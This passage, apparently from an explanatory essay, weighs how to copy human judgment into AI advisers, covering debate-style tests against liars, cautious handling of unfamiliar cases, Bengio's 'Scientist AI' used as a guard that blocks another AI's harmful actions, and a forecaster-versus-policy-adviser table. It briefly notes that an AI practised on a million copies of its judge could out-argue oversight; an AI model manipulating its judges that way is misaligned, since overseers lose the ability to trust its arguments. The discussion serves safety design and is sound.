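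Testing people with false arguments from a human liar is probably the most promising way to choose them for questions whose answers can't be checked against outcomes, because it directly tests whether they can resist clever arguments. But it relies on the skill carrying over to other subjects, and someone who spots a false argument about physics may miss one about ethics, especially if she would like it to be true. A human liar is also an easier test than a system that has already practised on a million copies of the judge.

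When a question depends on something people disagree about, Irving and Askell think an AI system can usually wait while they discuss it further. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that any system with a general job will meet unfamiliar conditions, and that nobody can specify the right behaviour for all of them in advance. He therefore wants research on how systems can detect such conditions and respond cautiously. A copied adviser could do this by comparing each new question with those its original had answered, and passing unfamiliar ones to a person. Waiting doesn't always work, though. Irving and Askell give the example of a driver whose brakes have failed and who has to steer one way or the other immediately.

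### Modelling the world instead of people

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed avoiding imitation altogether. They described a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world without acting in it or pursuing goals of its own. One part would form theories about what caused the data it has seen. Another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

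The Scientist AI would treat what people write as evidence to be explained. Suppose a minister announces that a new reactor is safe. A system that imitates people learns that ministers say such things. The Scientist AI would consider what might have led her to say it. The reactor may be safe, or she may want to reassure voters before an election. If asked whether the reactor is safe, the Scientist AI should give the probability that it is, which may be very different from the probability that a minister would say so.

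This would be an advantage over copying on questions of fact, because it could avoid errors that most people share, provided the data contain some trace of the truth. But it doesn't remove the need to choose whose judgment to trust on questions of value. A model of the world could predict which policies people will approve of after a year of reflection, but someone would still have to decide whether their approval makes a policy right. Users could also turn its answers into plans by asking which action would be most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system partly as a guard that would block another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high. People would have to decide what counts as harm and what probability of it to accept.

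### A weather forecaster and an adviser on AI policy

These arguments support five conditions for copying someone's judgment. Two very different jobs show how hard they can be to meet.

| Condition | Weather forecaster predicting rain | Adviser on AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| She has a scored record on the same task | Yes, with a new result every day | Only for her short-term predictions |
| Someone has checked for errors she shares with her colleagues | Easy, using rain gauges | Hard, and most forecasters have already underestimated AI progress together |
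| Her motives are good, or the job gives them little scope | Little scope | Jobs, funding and political loyalties all matter |
| The copy works in conditions like hers | Yes, in the same region with the same instruments | Unlikely, if many governments use it and lobbyists can study it |
| The copy matches her on new cases, including odd ones | Easy to check | Possible, by asking her the same questions |

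A builder could copy the weather forecaster fairly safely but might not gain much. In the study by Stewart and colleagues, forecasters did about as well as a simple regression, so a formula fitted to past rainfall may work just as well as the copy. The copy would be more useful if the forecaster notices something the instruments don't record, but then the builder has to find a way to record it. If a hundred towns use the same copy, they may all get the same wrong forecast at once. They will see the mistake in their rain gauges by evening and can stop using the copy. They should also retest it whenever the instruments change, and leave unusual storms to a human forecaster.

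The adviser's job is harder to copy because it combines several tasks. Suppose a minister wants to know whether companies should need a licence to train very large AI models. The answer depends partly on what those models will be able to do in six months, which forecasters with good recent scores on AI questions can help predict. It also depends on how much economic growth is worth giving up to reduce a small chance of disaster, and no forecasting record qualifies someone to decide that for a whole country.

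That leaves the adviser's skill at asking useful questions and finding the weak points in an argument. Debates like those Irving and Askell suggest could test whether she has this skill. If she does, a builder could copy it, preferably along with the same skill in a few advisers who usually disagree with her. The minister should see where the copies disagree, because averaging their answers would hide this. Each copy should answer one question and then start afresh, and lobbyists shouldn't be able to practise on it. It could also flag questions unlike any the adviser has answered, so that the minister could ask her directly.
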